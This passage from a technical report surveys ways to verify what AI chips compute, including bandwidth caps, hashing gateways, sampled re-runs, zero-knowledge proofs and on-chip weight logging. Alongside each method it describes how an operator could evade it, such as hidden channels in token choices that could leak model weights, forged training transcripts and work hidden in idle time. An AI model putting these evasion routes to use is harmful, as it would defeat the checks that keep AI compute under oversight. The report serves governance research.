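One proposal sets a threshold of one megabyte per second for traffic on the links, and an alarm for more than two gigabytes in an hour. The second rule matters because a monitor that takes a reading every 15 seconds can miss a short burst. Image generation stayed below the threshold, though it had worried earlier researchers because pictures are much larger than text. Video generation caused less traffic than image generation, even though video files are larger, because the chips took so long to make each video.

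In the low-communication test, the servers trained a model with eight billion weights and synchronised every 500 steps. This reduced total traffic about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the run because each synchronisation caused a burst of traffic far larger than any during inference.

Detecting this kind of training is easier than preventing it. If the one-megabyte threshold were a hard limit, sending 10 terabytes would take nearly four months, but sending 100 gigabytes would take only 28 hours. An operator who could tolerate that delay might finish the run, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin's result supports using the threshold as an alarm more strongly than as a cap.

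The text service in the test also had very little traffic. By the researchers' own estimate, a busy group of 72 GPUs needs 1.4 megabytes per second, which is above the proposed threshold. They chose that threshold for their own small cluster and expect operators with unusual needs to negotiate a different one. At frontier scale, a verifier would have to accept a higher limit, make the groups smaller or require operators to compress their text.

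### Three caps compared

In *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology, proposes a limit of 125 megabytes per second for each group of 72 GPUs, a thousand times what Scher and Thiergart allow for 128 GPUs. The limit is higher partly because newer chips process more tokens and because the company adds room for the formatting and encryption around each request. It estimates that text needs 5 to 6 megabytes per second and prompts full of images need 30 to 60, then doubles the highest figure.

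The table applies each cap to the 671-billion-weight model with ten-second steps. Ordinary training needs 134 gigabytes per second in each direction. The last column uses Scher and Thiergart's assumption that low-communication methods reduce this rate by a factor of 10,000, to 13.4 megabytes per second.

| Proposal | Cap per second, each way | Ordinary training | Low-communication training |
|---|---|---|---|
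| Scher and Thiergart | 125 kilobytes | About 1,000,000 times slower | 107 times slower |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 megabyte | 134,000 times slower | 13 times slower |
| Lucid Computing | 125 megabytes | 1,070 times slower | Not slowed by the cap |

All three caps would stop ordinary training, but only the tightest, 125 kilobytes per second, would do much to hinder the low-communication run. That cap may be too tight for honest operators, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy group of 72 GPUs needs more than ten times as much. With their figures for inference and Scher and Thiergart's assumption for training, the gap between the two is a factor of about ten, much smaller than 100,000.

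Lucid Computing's design relies on each group's limited memory as well as limited bandwidth, and is meant to prevent the training of models about ten times larger than those the groups serve. DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model in each group, along with its gradients and the optimizer's running averages. For a model with 60 trillion weights, those would fill the memory of 36 to 71 groups, so the groups would have to exchange data continually within every step. Customers' requests would also go to groups at random, making it hard for one group to send data to a specific other group. The company estimates that such a run would take at least 350 times as much chip time as usual. That figure comes from an AI-generated analysis of a system that Lucid Computing had not yet built or tested, and it doesn't apply to models small enough to fit in one group.

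### What honest operators would give up

Before a group can serve a model, it has to load the weights. At 125 kilobytes per second, loading the largest Llama 3.1 would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that periodically allows full speed, for example once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest judging traffic by its average over a longer period, or having a server that the verifier trusts check the weights before passing them on. They also point out that loading moves data in only one direction. A limiter could therefore allow full speed into the group while keeping the outgoing link slow, so that the group could receive a model without being able to send out its gradients.

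Companies already have a reason to restrict outgoing traffic. Anthropic does so to protect its models' weights from theft, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. Preventing theft requires a tighter limit than preventing training, because a thief could probably still succeed if copying a model took ten hours, but training would be hopelessly slow if each exchange of gradients took that long.

Images and video remain difficult to handle under the tightest cap. Scher and Thiergart suggest that most groups might have to handle only text, with extra oversight for the few that produce larger files. Models that use tools would also need changes. Under Lucid Computing's design, the chips would only run the model. Other machines would run any web search or program the model called for and send back the result as a new request. The company thinks most services could adapt with modest effort, but researchers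 who test and modify their software on the same chips would find it much harder.

The size of the groups is also a compromise. AI services run most efficiently on large groups, which is partly why Scher and Thiergart chose 128 chips. Eight H100s could not even hold the largest Llama 3.1 model in 16-bit format. But a larger group can also do more training without sending anything outside the group.

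### Training that stays under the cap

Training inside a single group is the most serious gap for a rule with low thresholds. At 40% of their rated speed, 128 H100s perform 10^22 operations in a little over two days, enough to require approval under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. They would reach 10^24, where the treaty's ban begins, in about seven and a half months. A newer group of 72 GPUs would reach it in about 40 days using 8-bit arithmetic, at the speed Lucid Computing assumes. Memory wouldn't prevent such training either. At 16 bytes per weight, 128 H100s can hold the weights, gradients and running averages for a model of about 640 billion weights, though training needs some more memory for its calculations.

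A cap on the links would therefore have to be combined with another method, such as a training detector on each group. The cap is better suited to rules on the very largest runs, because one group of 128 H100s would take more than 60 years to perform 10^26 operations.

In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate text need little bandwidth except when they receive new weights. Sending a 62-gigabyte copy of the weights, as in INTELLECT-2, would take 17 hours at one megabyte per second and nearly six days at 125 kilobytes per second. The cap would slow such a run considerably unless the operator could use the exception for loading models. Fast loading only every 48 hours would still severely restrict a run like *Qwen-CUA*, which updated its weights every seven minutes. A run that did all its generating and updating inside one group of chips would avoid the cap.

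Sarbakysh and Moskvin left reinforcement learning and LoRA for later work. If LoRA trains 1% as many weights as full training, the 671-billion-weight model still produces about 13 gigabytes of gradients per step. That is 1.3 gigabytes per second in each direction, over a thousand times the one-megabyte cap. So LoRA alone would not bring a large run across many groups under the limit, but it might if combined with low-communication methods. Many LoRA runs are also small enough to fit inside one group.

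The cap also lets operators generate synthetic data. Scher and Thiergart warn that limits on the links may no longer slow developers much if they come to use most of their computing to generate data and relatively little to update weights.

### Who controls the limiter

The prototype by Sarbakysh and Moskvin runs on the operator's own machines, and they describe it as "trivially spoofable". It also monitors only the links used in the experiment, while a real server has others, including those for managing the machines. They think engineers could deploy such a monitor in a couple of weeks. They see it as a voluntary way for companies to build confidence within one country, not as a check on a hostile government.

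A first improvement is to move the limiter off the main computer. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design, which builds hardware for AI verification, made a prototype in 2026 that limits the bandwidth of each tray, a removable unit of a server rack. The prototype uses data processing units (DPUs). Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes these as programmable network processors with their own memory, which sit between the network and the server's main processor. Software on the main processor would have a harder time interfering with a limit on the DPU. But the verifier still has to be sure that the operator has not reprogrammed a DPU or connected a cable around it.

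Scher and Thiergart propose setting the limit with a physical switch on the network equipment. The switch would have two settings, one for about a megabit per second and one for full speed, perhaps 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors could check the setting in person or by security camera, without seeing any of the operator's data or code. They would also have to check the equipment's supply chain, in case someone had altered a slow cable to carry more. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this hardware could be ready in less than two years.

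The operator could still hide a second connection. A wireless device as fast as a 5G phone, at about 500 megabits per second, would carry 500 times as much data as Scher and Thiergart's cap allows, and researchers have trained a model with a billion weights over links of that speed. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each group in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

The enclosure wouldn't have to block every leak, and accepting small ones makes the defences much cheaper. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that a leak of a few kilobits per second is useless for training in which the groups synchronise at every step. At five kilobits per second, copying a 70-billion-weight model would take over three years, even at one byte per weight.

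A switch is easy to reverse, which is useful if governments later decide that a large training run is safe. It also lets a country leaving an agreement quickly turn its separate groups back into a training cluster. A fixed set built into the chips would be harder to undo, but nobody could add it to chips operators already own.

### A draft rule for chip exports

In March 2026, US officials were considering a similar limit for chips sold abroad. According to *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, a draft rule would have required licences even for installations of fewer than 1,000 chips. A small buyer could avoid the licence if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer agreed to use software that prevented anyone from linking them into a larger cluster. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules, but they were not final.

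The exemption was aimed at a different problem from Scher and Thiergart's cap. It would have stopped a buyer from assembling a large cluster out of many small purchases, but not from training on the chips in one purchase. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed can perform 10^24 operations in about a month, but would need eight years to perform 10^26.

Software on the buyer's machines has the same weakness as Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor, and an exporter is less able to inspect a building in another country. Such a rule would also have to define a link by its speed, because chips in separate buildings can exchange data over the internet. An ordinary one-gigabit connection carries up to 125 megabytes per second, about nine times what the low-communication run of the 671-billion-weight model would need.

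## Recording data traffic and re-running the work

An operator can show what its chips computed by recording all data that enters and leaves its data centre and letting a verifier rerun samples of the recorded work. A cap on traffic can't show this, because it only limits how much data the chips can exchange. If the declared model reproduces the recorded reply to a recorded prompt, the verifier has more direct evidence of inference than a power reading that resembles it.

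1. The operator declares its models and gives the verifier a hash of each model's weights.
2. A device on the data centre's outside links hashes every prompt and reply as it passes. The verifier stores the hashes and the operator stores the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator sends the data behind those hashes, along with the model, to a facility that both sides accept. The facility checks the data against the hashes and runs the prompts again.
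5. The facility tells the verifier only whether the replies match.

The operator has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick, and it can't swap a record afterwards without changing the hash.

The facility needs the exact weights behind each sampled reply. If samples from Monday and Friday match the same weights, they came from the same model. Chips that generate text for reinforcement learning receive new weights every few minutes, so their operator would have to keep declaring new models. The check would therefore help distinguish this work from ordinary inference, which is hard to do from power or chip counters.

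For the re-runs, Baker and colleagues suggest building small "trusted clusters" that both sides could physically secure. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) combines a mutually verified data centre with special-purpose hardware in ordinary ones, and concludes that this kind of verification could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

### What a hash hides

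A hash function turns data of any length into a short number called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same data always produce the same hash, but changing a single letter produces an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from the hash or to find two different inputs with the same hash.

A verifier who holds only hashes can't read customers' text, but can count the hashes and note when they arrive, which shows how busy the service is. The verifier can also try to guess the text. Chatbots often send replies one token at a time, and a model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and recover every reply by matching the results to the recorded hashes.

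Cankaya and colleagues calculate how much text each hash must cover to prevent this. They assume that an attacker has a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining, which compute 200 trillion hashes a second, or 5.2 × 10^20 in a month. If only about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow any given token, the chip could guess a sequence of up to

log(5.2 × 10^20) / log(1,000) ≈ 6.9 tokens.

They recommend at least ten tokens per hash. The same chip would then need about 160 million years to try all 1,000^10 possible sequences. Hashing 100 packets together would also solve the problem.

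Hashing packets in larger groups means storing fewer hashes but re-running more work for each check. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and the model writes a 120-token reply followed by a 70-token reply. The first hash covers the whole first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second, so the facility needs both prompts to reproduce it. If a single hash covered a month of traffic, checking it would require re-running the whole month.

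### A gateway that neither side has to trust

An operator who controls the hashing device could leave out some of the traffic, and a verifier who controls it could have it copy customers' data. The two sides might also be unable to agree on a processor that both trust, since a factory can hide a backdoor in a chip. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that doesn't require such a processor.

The gateway sits on the links between the data centre and the outside world, including the operator's other sites. Customers' messages arrive encrypted, and the gateway handles them just after the data centre decrypts them and before they reach the chips.

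1. A prompt arrives as a series of packets, each with some contents and a header that says where it is going.
2. The gateway rewrites the parts of the header that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, because they could carry hidden messages. Choosing between just two port numbers 1,000 times a second could transmit about 10 megabytes a day.
3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message.
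4. It hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier over a separate optical fibre.
5. The packets continue to the chips, and replies take the same route in reverse.

The new header values have to be random, because predictable ones would let attackers hijack connections. But if one side chose them, it could use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them together. Suppose the operator's device picks 1011 and the verifier's picks 0110. The gateway writes a 1 wherever the two differ, which gives 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each has to lock in its choice before seeing the other's.

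The other checks rely on splitting the light in an optical fibre to copy the signal, which needs no processor that anyone could reprogram.

| What could go wrong | How the other side would know or prevent it |
|---|---|
| The gateway ignores the agreed random values | Each side's own device reads a copy of the rewritten packets |
| The hash processor sends customers' data to the verifier | The operator reads a copy of everything sent and compares it with its own hashes |
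| The hash processor signals through tiny delays | The operator's equipment sends out the hashes on a fixed schedule |
| The operator's equipment alters the hashes | The verifier's hash processor reads a copy of what that equipment sends |

This is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of it in software and think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Storage looks affordable. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that sends each token separately, they estimate the operator would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of data a year, which would take about €22.5 million of hard drives. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and sending several tokens together would reduce the storage cost considerably.

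Hashing the traffic fast enough is harder. Amodo Design tested how fast one 32-core server could hash the traffic on a 400-gigabit link. With packets of 1,500 bytes or more, the two fastest hash functions kept up with the link. With packets of 512 bytes or less, none of the functions did, and a chatbot that sends one token at a time produces packets of about 200 bytes. A data centre's outside links are often slower, at around 100 gigabits. The two fastest functions also need a secret key, which suits a device that the verifier controls. In the gateway design, however, the operator would also need the key to recompute the hashes, which could make it easier to forge a record. Cankaya and colleagues propose reconfigurable chips running a standard hash function without a key, which they estimate could handle about 410 gigabits a second.

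### What the gateway leaves out

The gateway makes it hard to remove results from a data centre, but does not directly stop hidden work inside, such as an operator secretly training a model. Sending out the weights would be difficult, because the facility could not reproduce that traffic by running the declared model. Serving the new model to customers would also fail the check, since its replies would not match the declared model's.

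Some valuable results are very small, though. For example, a single bit can record which of two training methods worked better. Cankaya and colleagues accept that hidden computing combined with tiny signals remains a risk that other methods have to address. One option is to tap the links between servers as well, which would capture the numbers that chips exchange while they compute. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved engineering problems with such taps, such as whether the light would need amplifying after a splitter divides it, and suggests starting with a demonstration limited to inference.

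The design also assumes that data can leave only through the gateway. As with a cap on traffic, inspectors would have to look for hidden connections, including signals sent through the power lines. The gateway doesn't limit secret messages coming in, since customers can write whatever they like in their prompts. It also can't reveal anything about chips in an undeclared building.

### How many records to re-run

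A verifier can't re-run everything without a second data centre as large as the first, but a small random sample is surprisingly effective. If a share p of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is genuine with probability 1 − p. The chance that k random records are all genuine is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.001 and k = 3,200, this is 1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96.

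| Share of records that are false | Chance that 3,200 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 27% | About 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 3% | About 300,000 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one to find the same share of false records. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second, or 200 million a second for a cluster of 100,000. If each record contained 2,000 tokens, the cluster would produce 3,200 records in about a thirtieth of a second.

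But 0.1% of a large data centre is a lot of computing. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, it equals the output of 100 chips, which at 40% of their rated speed would pass the draft treaty's approval threshold of 10^22 operations in about three days. Repeating the sample helps catch an operator who keeps cheating. If 0.01% of records are false, 3,200 checks a month have a 98% chance of finding at least one within a year.

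The formula assumes that the operator can't predict which records the verifier will choose, and that the facility recognises every false record it examines. If it recognised only half of them, p would effectively halve, and the chance of detection in the main example would fall from 96% to 80%. How reliably a facility can recognise a false record depends on how closely it can reproduce a genuine one.

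### Why the same inference can give different replies

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

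A GPU divides long sums among thousands of processors. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) explain that chip makers' software and the timing of the processors can both change the order of addition. The same model can therefore give slightly different numbers on two kinds of chip, or even in two runs on the same chip.

These differences are usually too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can change which one the model produces. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the reply may be completely different. A facility that only regenerated the reply and compared the text would often wrongly flag an honest operator.

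The facility can avoid most of this problem by checking one token at a time. It gives the model the prompt and the recorded reply up to a given token, calculates what should come next, and compares that with the record. One disagreement doesn't affect later comparisons. The facility also has to reproduce the deliberate randomness in a chatbot's replies. Chatbots choose among likely tokens using random numbers, which software generates from a starting value called a seed. If the operator has to use an agreed seed, the facility can work out which token the chatbot should have chosen.

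DiFR, a method Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. It measures how far the recorded tokens depart from the expected ones, allowing for small numerical differences. For the basic version, the operator supplies only the reply and the settings that produced it. In another version, the operator also records a compressed fingerprint of the model's intermediate results. This version needed only two output tokens to distinguish the declared model almost perfectly from a copy made cheaper to run by rounding its weights to four bits.

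Yao and colleagues also accept small differences, but they check individual operations inside the model. They reject a result if the error exceeds what the standard for computer arithmetic allows, or what they have measured on real chips.

Amodo Design is piloting a system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s, as described in its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The company gives "inference and not training" as an example of a claim that verification might test, but reports no results yet. It also describes a separate test site at Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on racks of H100 servers and publishes its findings, including failures.

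### Hidden data in the leftover variation

If the facility accepts several slightly different replies as genuine, an operator can choose among them to send a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues take their estimate of this leak from Rinberg and colleagues. A token from a vocabulary of about 152,000 can carry at most 17 bits. When replies are checked with an agreed seed, the operator can use less than 0.5% of that, or about 0.1 bits per token, for hidden messages.

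That is tiny for one reply but adds up across a data centre. If 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the total is 400 million tokens a second. At 0.1 bits per token, the hidden channel carries 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the data centre is fully busy and the operator controls every reply. Even so, the channel could carry far more than the other leaks that Cankaya and colleagues expect to remain. Faking hardware failures at the normal rate, for example, would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

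Exact matching would close this channel. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the variation comes from rounding decisions that a verifier can predict and reproduce by simulating the GPU in software. Common inference programs give the same result, down to the last bit, when every condition is the same, including the kind of chip, the software version and the other requests that the chip processed at the same time. If the operator records all of these conditions, the facility can demand an exact match.

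An exact check can also reveal hidden work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* warns that an operator could process undeclared requests alongside declared ones. An approximate check would still accept the declared replies. But the number of requests in a batch can affect the rounding, so an exact check may detect that requests are missing from the record.

Developers are also removing the variation at its source. Cankaya and colleagues point to DeepSeek's 2026 release of software whose results don't depend on the other requests in the batch, reportedly with little loss of speed. Such software would leave an operator with fewer acceptable replies to choose from and make re-runs much simpler. But undeclared requests would no longer affect the replies to other requests, so a verifier would lose that evidence of them. A verifier might therefore prefer deterministic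 software whose results still depend on the batch.

### From genuine replies to nothing else running

Re-running samples can show that the declared replies are genuine, but chips that produced genuine replies in the morning could have trained a model in the afternoon. Baker and colleagues treat checking declared work and ruling out undeclared work as separate goals. To achieve the second, the verifier also has to account for the chips' time.

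The samples show that the records are accurate, so the verifier can add up all the records, including those that nobody re-ran, and compare the total with the most that the chips could have done:

unexplained share = 1 − (recorded tokens / most tokens the chips could produce)

At 2,000 tokens a second, a GPU can produce 172.8 million tokens a day. If the records contain 130 million tokens for each GPU, they account for 75% of the day and leave six hours unexplained. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, those hours equal the full-time use of 25,000 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would take about 28 hours to reach 10^24 operations, the level at which the treaty's ban applies. An ordinary chatbot service has fewer customers at night, so its idle time could be enough for a forbidden training run even if every recorded reply were genuine.

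The verifier also has to know how fast the chips can work. If the operator's software is better than the facility's and can produce 2,500 tokens a second, the operator can finish what looks like a full day's work in 80% of the day. Estimating a workload's maximum speed on a given cluster is an open problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

A chip that is always busy may still have spare arithmetic capacity, because memory speed limits decoding. A 70-billion-parameter model that produces 2,000 tokens a second performs 2.8 × 10^14 operations a second, or 28% of an H100's rated speed. Hidden work that needs a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic might run alongside it. Power readings can only loosely limit such work.

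Memory has to be accounted for separately. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, and the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140, leaving 500. Customers' unfinished replies fill a constantly changing share of that. At 16 bytes per parameter, 500 gigabytes could hold the weights, gradients and running averages needed to train a model with about 31 billion parameters.

An operator can reduce the unexplained share by using idle time for calculations that the verifier can check and by filling spare memory with random data, as in the tests by Monfared and colleagues. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes memory tests of this kind as an optional addition to network taps.

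Regularly wiping the chips' memory would also help, because a hidden training run has to keep its weights from one step to the next. But wiping it reliably is difficult. One early attempt to wipe a rack in a way that an outsider could verify reportedly took about 24 hours and missed more than 100 terabytes of storage.

Under some proposals, operators would prove only how their computing was split between training and inference. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that such totals reveal too little about compliance and that a verifier needs tamper-proof evidence of individual workloads. A verifier needs to sample workloads as well as check totals, because an operator could otherwise invent enough replies to account for the day's computing. The totals are still necessary, since an operator could otherwise record a few genuine replies and hide everything else.

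### Cryptographic proofs instead of re-runs

To have its work re-run, an operator must show it to a facility. A zero-knowledge proof instead lets the operator show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. The operator writes the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers, commits to the weights and the intermediate results, and answers random challenges about them, which an operator that had cheated would almost certainly fail.

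The challenges are efficient because they can compress very long sums. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of many terms. In a method called sumcheck, each round of challenge and answer halves the number of terms, so 30 rounds can check a sum of about a billion terms. The verifier's part usually takes seconds at most.

The operator's part is much slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that proofs often use 256-bit whole numbers, while AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. A proof must also account for every intermediate result. For a single LoRA step on a model with seven billion weights, this took about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, although the prover handled one layer at a time.

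Xia and colleagues measured several systems on A100 GPUs. To prove one layer of a seven-billion-weight model reading 2,048 tokens, a public version of a system called zkLLM took 47.8 seconds, so all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes. At half its rated speed, an A100 can run the whole model on the same text in about 0.2 seconds, which makes the full proof roughly 8,000 times slower. (The slowdowns of 249 to 341 times that Xia and colleagues report are for a single proved layer.)

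Newer systems are much faster. The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens a second on one H100 for a model with 31 billion weights. If a chip serving customers produces 2,000 tokens a second, proving all its replies would still take about 38 other chips.

Training is harder to prove, because the proof also has to cover the backward pass and the optimizer update. VeriLoRA, a proof system for LoRA fine-tuning, takes 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Its developers put the slowdown at about 1,000 times, while Xia and colleagues measured up to 11,100 times. A faster kind of proof shows that a finished model performs as well as the operator claims on test data chosen by an auditor. Such a proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, but it does not show how the operator trained the model.

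Two methods need less computation because they check only random parts of a calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the operator commits to all of a model's intermediate values. The verifier picks one output value and checks it against the values and weights that produced it, then picks one of those values and repeats the check until it reaches the input. This reduces the time to create a proof from minutes to milliseconds. But it reveals the weights and values along the path, and it is designed mainly to detect an operator who used a substantially different model.

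In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply sampling to fine-tuning as well as inference. They divide a training run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The operator commits to the numbers that enter and leave each block. The customer later picks some blocks, and a trusted enclave (a protected area of a processor) reruns them without showing the customer the weights.

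| Method | Largest model in these tests | Cost to the operator | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running sampled inference | Not yet tested as a full system | About the same computing as the sampled work, plus storage | Everything to the facility, but only a verdict to the verifier |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | 31 billion weights | 0.02 seconds per token at best, 0.4 for zkLLM | Neither weights nor private inputs |
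| Zero-knowledge proof of a LoRA step | 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes per step | Neither weights nor training data |
| Proof of random paths | 7 billion weights | Milliseconds per reply | Some weights and intermediate values |
| Re-running sampled training blocks | 14 billion weights | 11–36% slower training, plus storage and re-runs | Sampled blocks to the enclave, but only a verdict to the customer |

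Re-execution takes less compute than zero-knowledge proofs for frontier models, but sampling makes proofs less impractical than the slowdowns suggest. At 25 minutes each, 3,200 proofs for the seven-billion-weight model would take one A100 about 57 days, or 57 A100s one day. If proving time rose in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 671 billion would need about 5,400 chips for a day. That is a lot of compute, but not an absurd amount for the owner of 100,000 chips, although no system in Xia and colleagues' review had handled such a large model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats re-execution in an isolated facility as the main plan and zero-knowledge proofs as the alternative if they mature.

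A proof can show that a reply came from the declared weights, but not what else the chips did that day, so the verifier still has to account for the chips' time. Xia and colleagues also describe an attack in which an operator chooses weights that make a large model equivalent to a much smaller one. The proof is still valid, but the chips can produce the replies with far less work than the verifier expects and spend the remaining time on something else. A facility that re-runs the work can at least check the weights for this trick, whereas a zero-knowledge proof hides them.

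## Verification built into the chip

A verifier who watches a chip from outside, through its power cable or network link, has to infer what the chip is computing. The chip itself holds more direct evidence, because the weights are in its memory and its processors execute every instruction. Several proposals would have the chip record this evidence, report on it or act on it. They all need hardware that the operator can't alter, even though the operator owns it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chip security usually protects a chip's user against outsiders, whereas here the user is the possible attacker.

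### Logging the weights

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save samples of the weights in their memory. The operator would later have to account for each sample. Training changes the weights at every step, so a given set of values identifies the run that produced it.

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) briefly stops the work and copies the chip's share of the weights to the operator's storage.
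2. The firmware hashes the copy. It either keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. For every training run, the operator saves a transcript, which consists of the settings, the training data in order and a series of complete copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The verifier receives only hashes of it.
4. An inspector picks some of the operator's chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
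5. For each hash, the operator has to supply the original weights and the matching transcript to a cluster that both sides trust. The cluster re-runs a few stretches of the training and tests whether each one ends close to the next checkpoint.
6. If the transcript passes, the same cluster checks whether the run obeyed the rules and reports the result.

The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights beforehand.

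Unlike physical monitors, this scheme could show whether anyone has produced a large new model. A genuine transcript shows how much computing the run used, what data the model was trained on, and how well the finished model performs on agreed tests.

Transcripts are also the weakest part. The check adapts proof of learning, a method developers can use to show that they trained a particular model, and researchers have already forged such proofs. An operator hiding a forbidden run would have an advantage over those researchers because it knows the true transcript and might use more computing power on the forgery than on the training itself.

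Shavit suggests making the operator commit to its data and settings before a run starts, when nobody can know what the weights will be at the next snapshot. That doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during the run. Shavit left a provably secure check as an open problem, and in 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated the approach as needing research.

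The firmware also has to determine when to take a snapshot. Shavit saw no straightforward way for it to distinguish neural network training from unrelated work, such as running a climate model, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until somebody found a way. The detectors that researchers built in 2026 could help the firmware make this distinction.

Shavit suggests taking snapshots during inference as well. Comparing them should help distinguish inference from training, because a chip that serves one fixed model holds the same weights in every snapshot, while training changes them. LoRA would be an exception, because it changes only a small set of added weights, which the firmware would also have to find.

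### How many chips to inspect

The inspector needs to find only one chip with an incriminating snapshot. The chance that a randomly chosen chip has one is

q = (chips in the run / all chips) × (1 − e^(−fT)),

where f is the average number of snapshots per day and T is the length of the run in days. The second factor is the chance that the chip took at least one snapshot during the run. Shavit uses f = 0.1 and T = 30, which makes it 0.95. To have a 90% chance of success, the inspector has to check log(0.1) / log(1 − q) chips.

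The table applies this to an operator with 100,000 H100s, using Shavit's assumption that the chips run at full speed.

| Forbidden computing in 30 days | H100s it occupies | Chance that one random chip shows it | Chips to inspect each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 38,600 | 37% | 5 |
| 10^25 operations | 3,860 | 3.7% | 62 |
| 10^24 operations | 386 | 0.37% | 627 |

"Forbidden computing" means the operations a run performs after it passes the legal limit, because a snapshot taken before that point is no evidence of a breach. If the limit is 10^24 operations, the last row therefore describes a run of 2 × 10^24 operations. Spreading the same run over more months hardly helps the operator, because the run uses fewer chips but goes through more rounds of inspection.

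The number of inspections is manageable for very large runs. To catch runs of about 10^25 operations among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that 232,000 inspections a year would be needed. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, compared with the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed in 2021. Catching much smaller runs would require inspecting a much larger share of the chips. Four H100s can perform 10^22 operations in a month, and to find them among 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine nearly half of the chips every month.

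### Signed readings

A less ambitious approach is to protect the counters that chips already have. Rahman and Tajdari's results for chip owners depend on such protection, which software alone can't provide.

O'Gara and colleagues describe how a chip could let a verifier check that its readings are genuine. The chip generates a pair of linked numbers, a private key that never leaves it and a public key that the verifier receives in advance. A protected part of the chip signs each reading with the private key, and the public key lets the verifier confirm that the reading came from that chip and that nobody has changed it. A signature alone would not stop the owner from replaying last week's readings, so each reading must also include a number from a counter that only goes up, or the time from a protected clock. The chip must also refuse to start firmware without an approved signature, because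 otherwise the owner could replace the code that takes the readings.

With all this in place, an owner would have roughly the same options as a cloud tenant. A disguised training run would still produce readings that are genuine and correctly signed but misleading. The verifier also has to know the total number of chips, because an operator could report honestly on some and leave out the rest.

The H100 already collects much of the data a governance meter would need. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it counts operations, instructions, memory accesses and the data it sends over NVLink. Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters didn't include NVLink traffic, which might make training across several chips easier to recognise. But engineers designed the H100's counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so the paper describes them as the cheapest basis for a governance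 meter and the weakest against a determined owner.

A sturdier design for new chips would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks for permission to keep working. At about 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Nobody had built a working prototype when the paper appeared.

### Attestation

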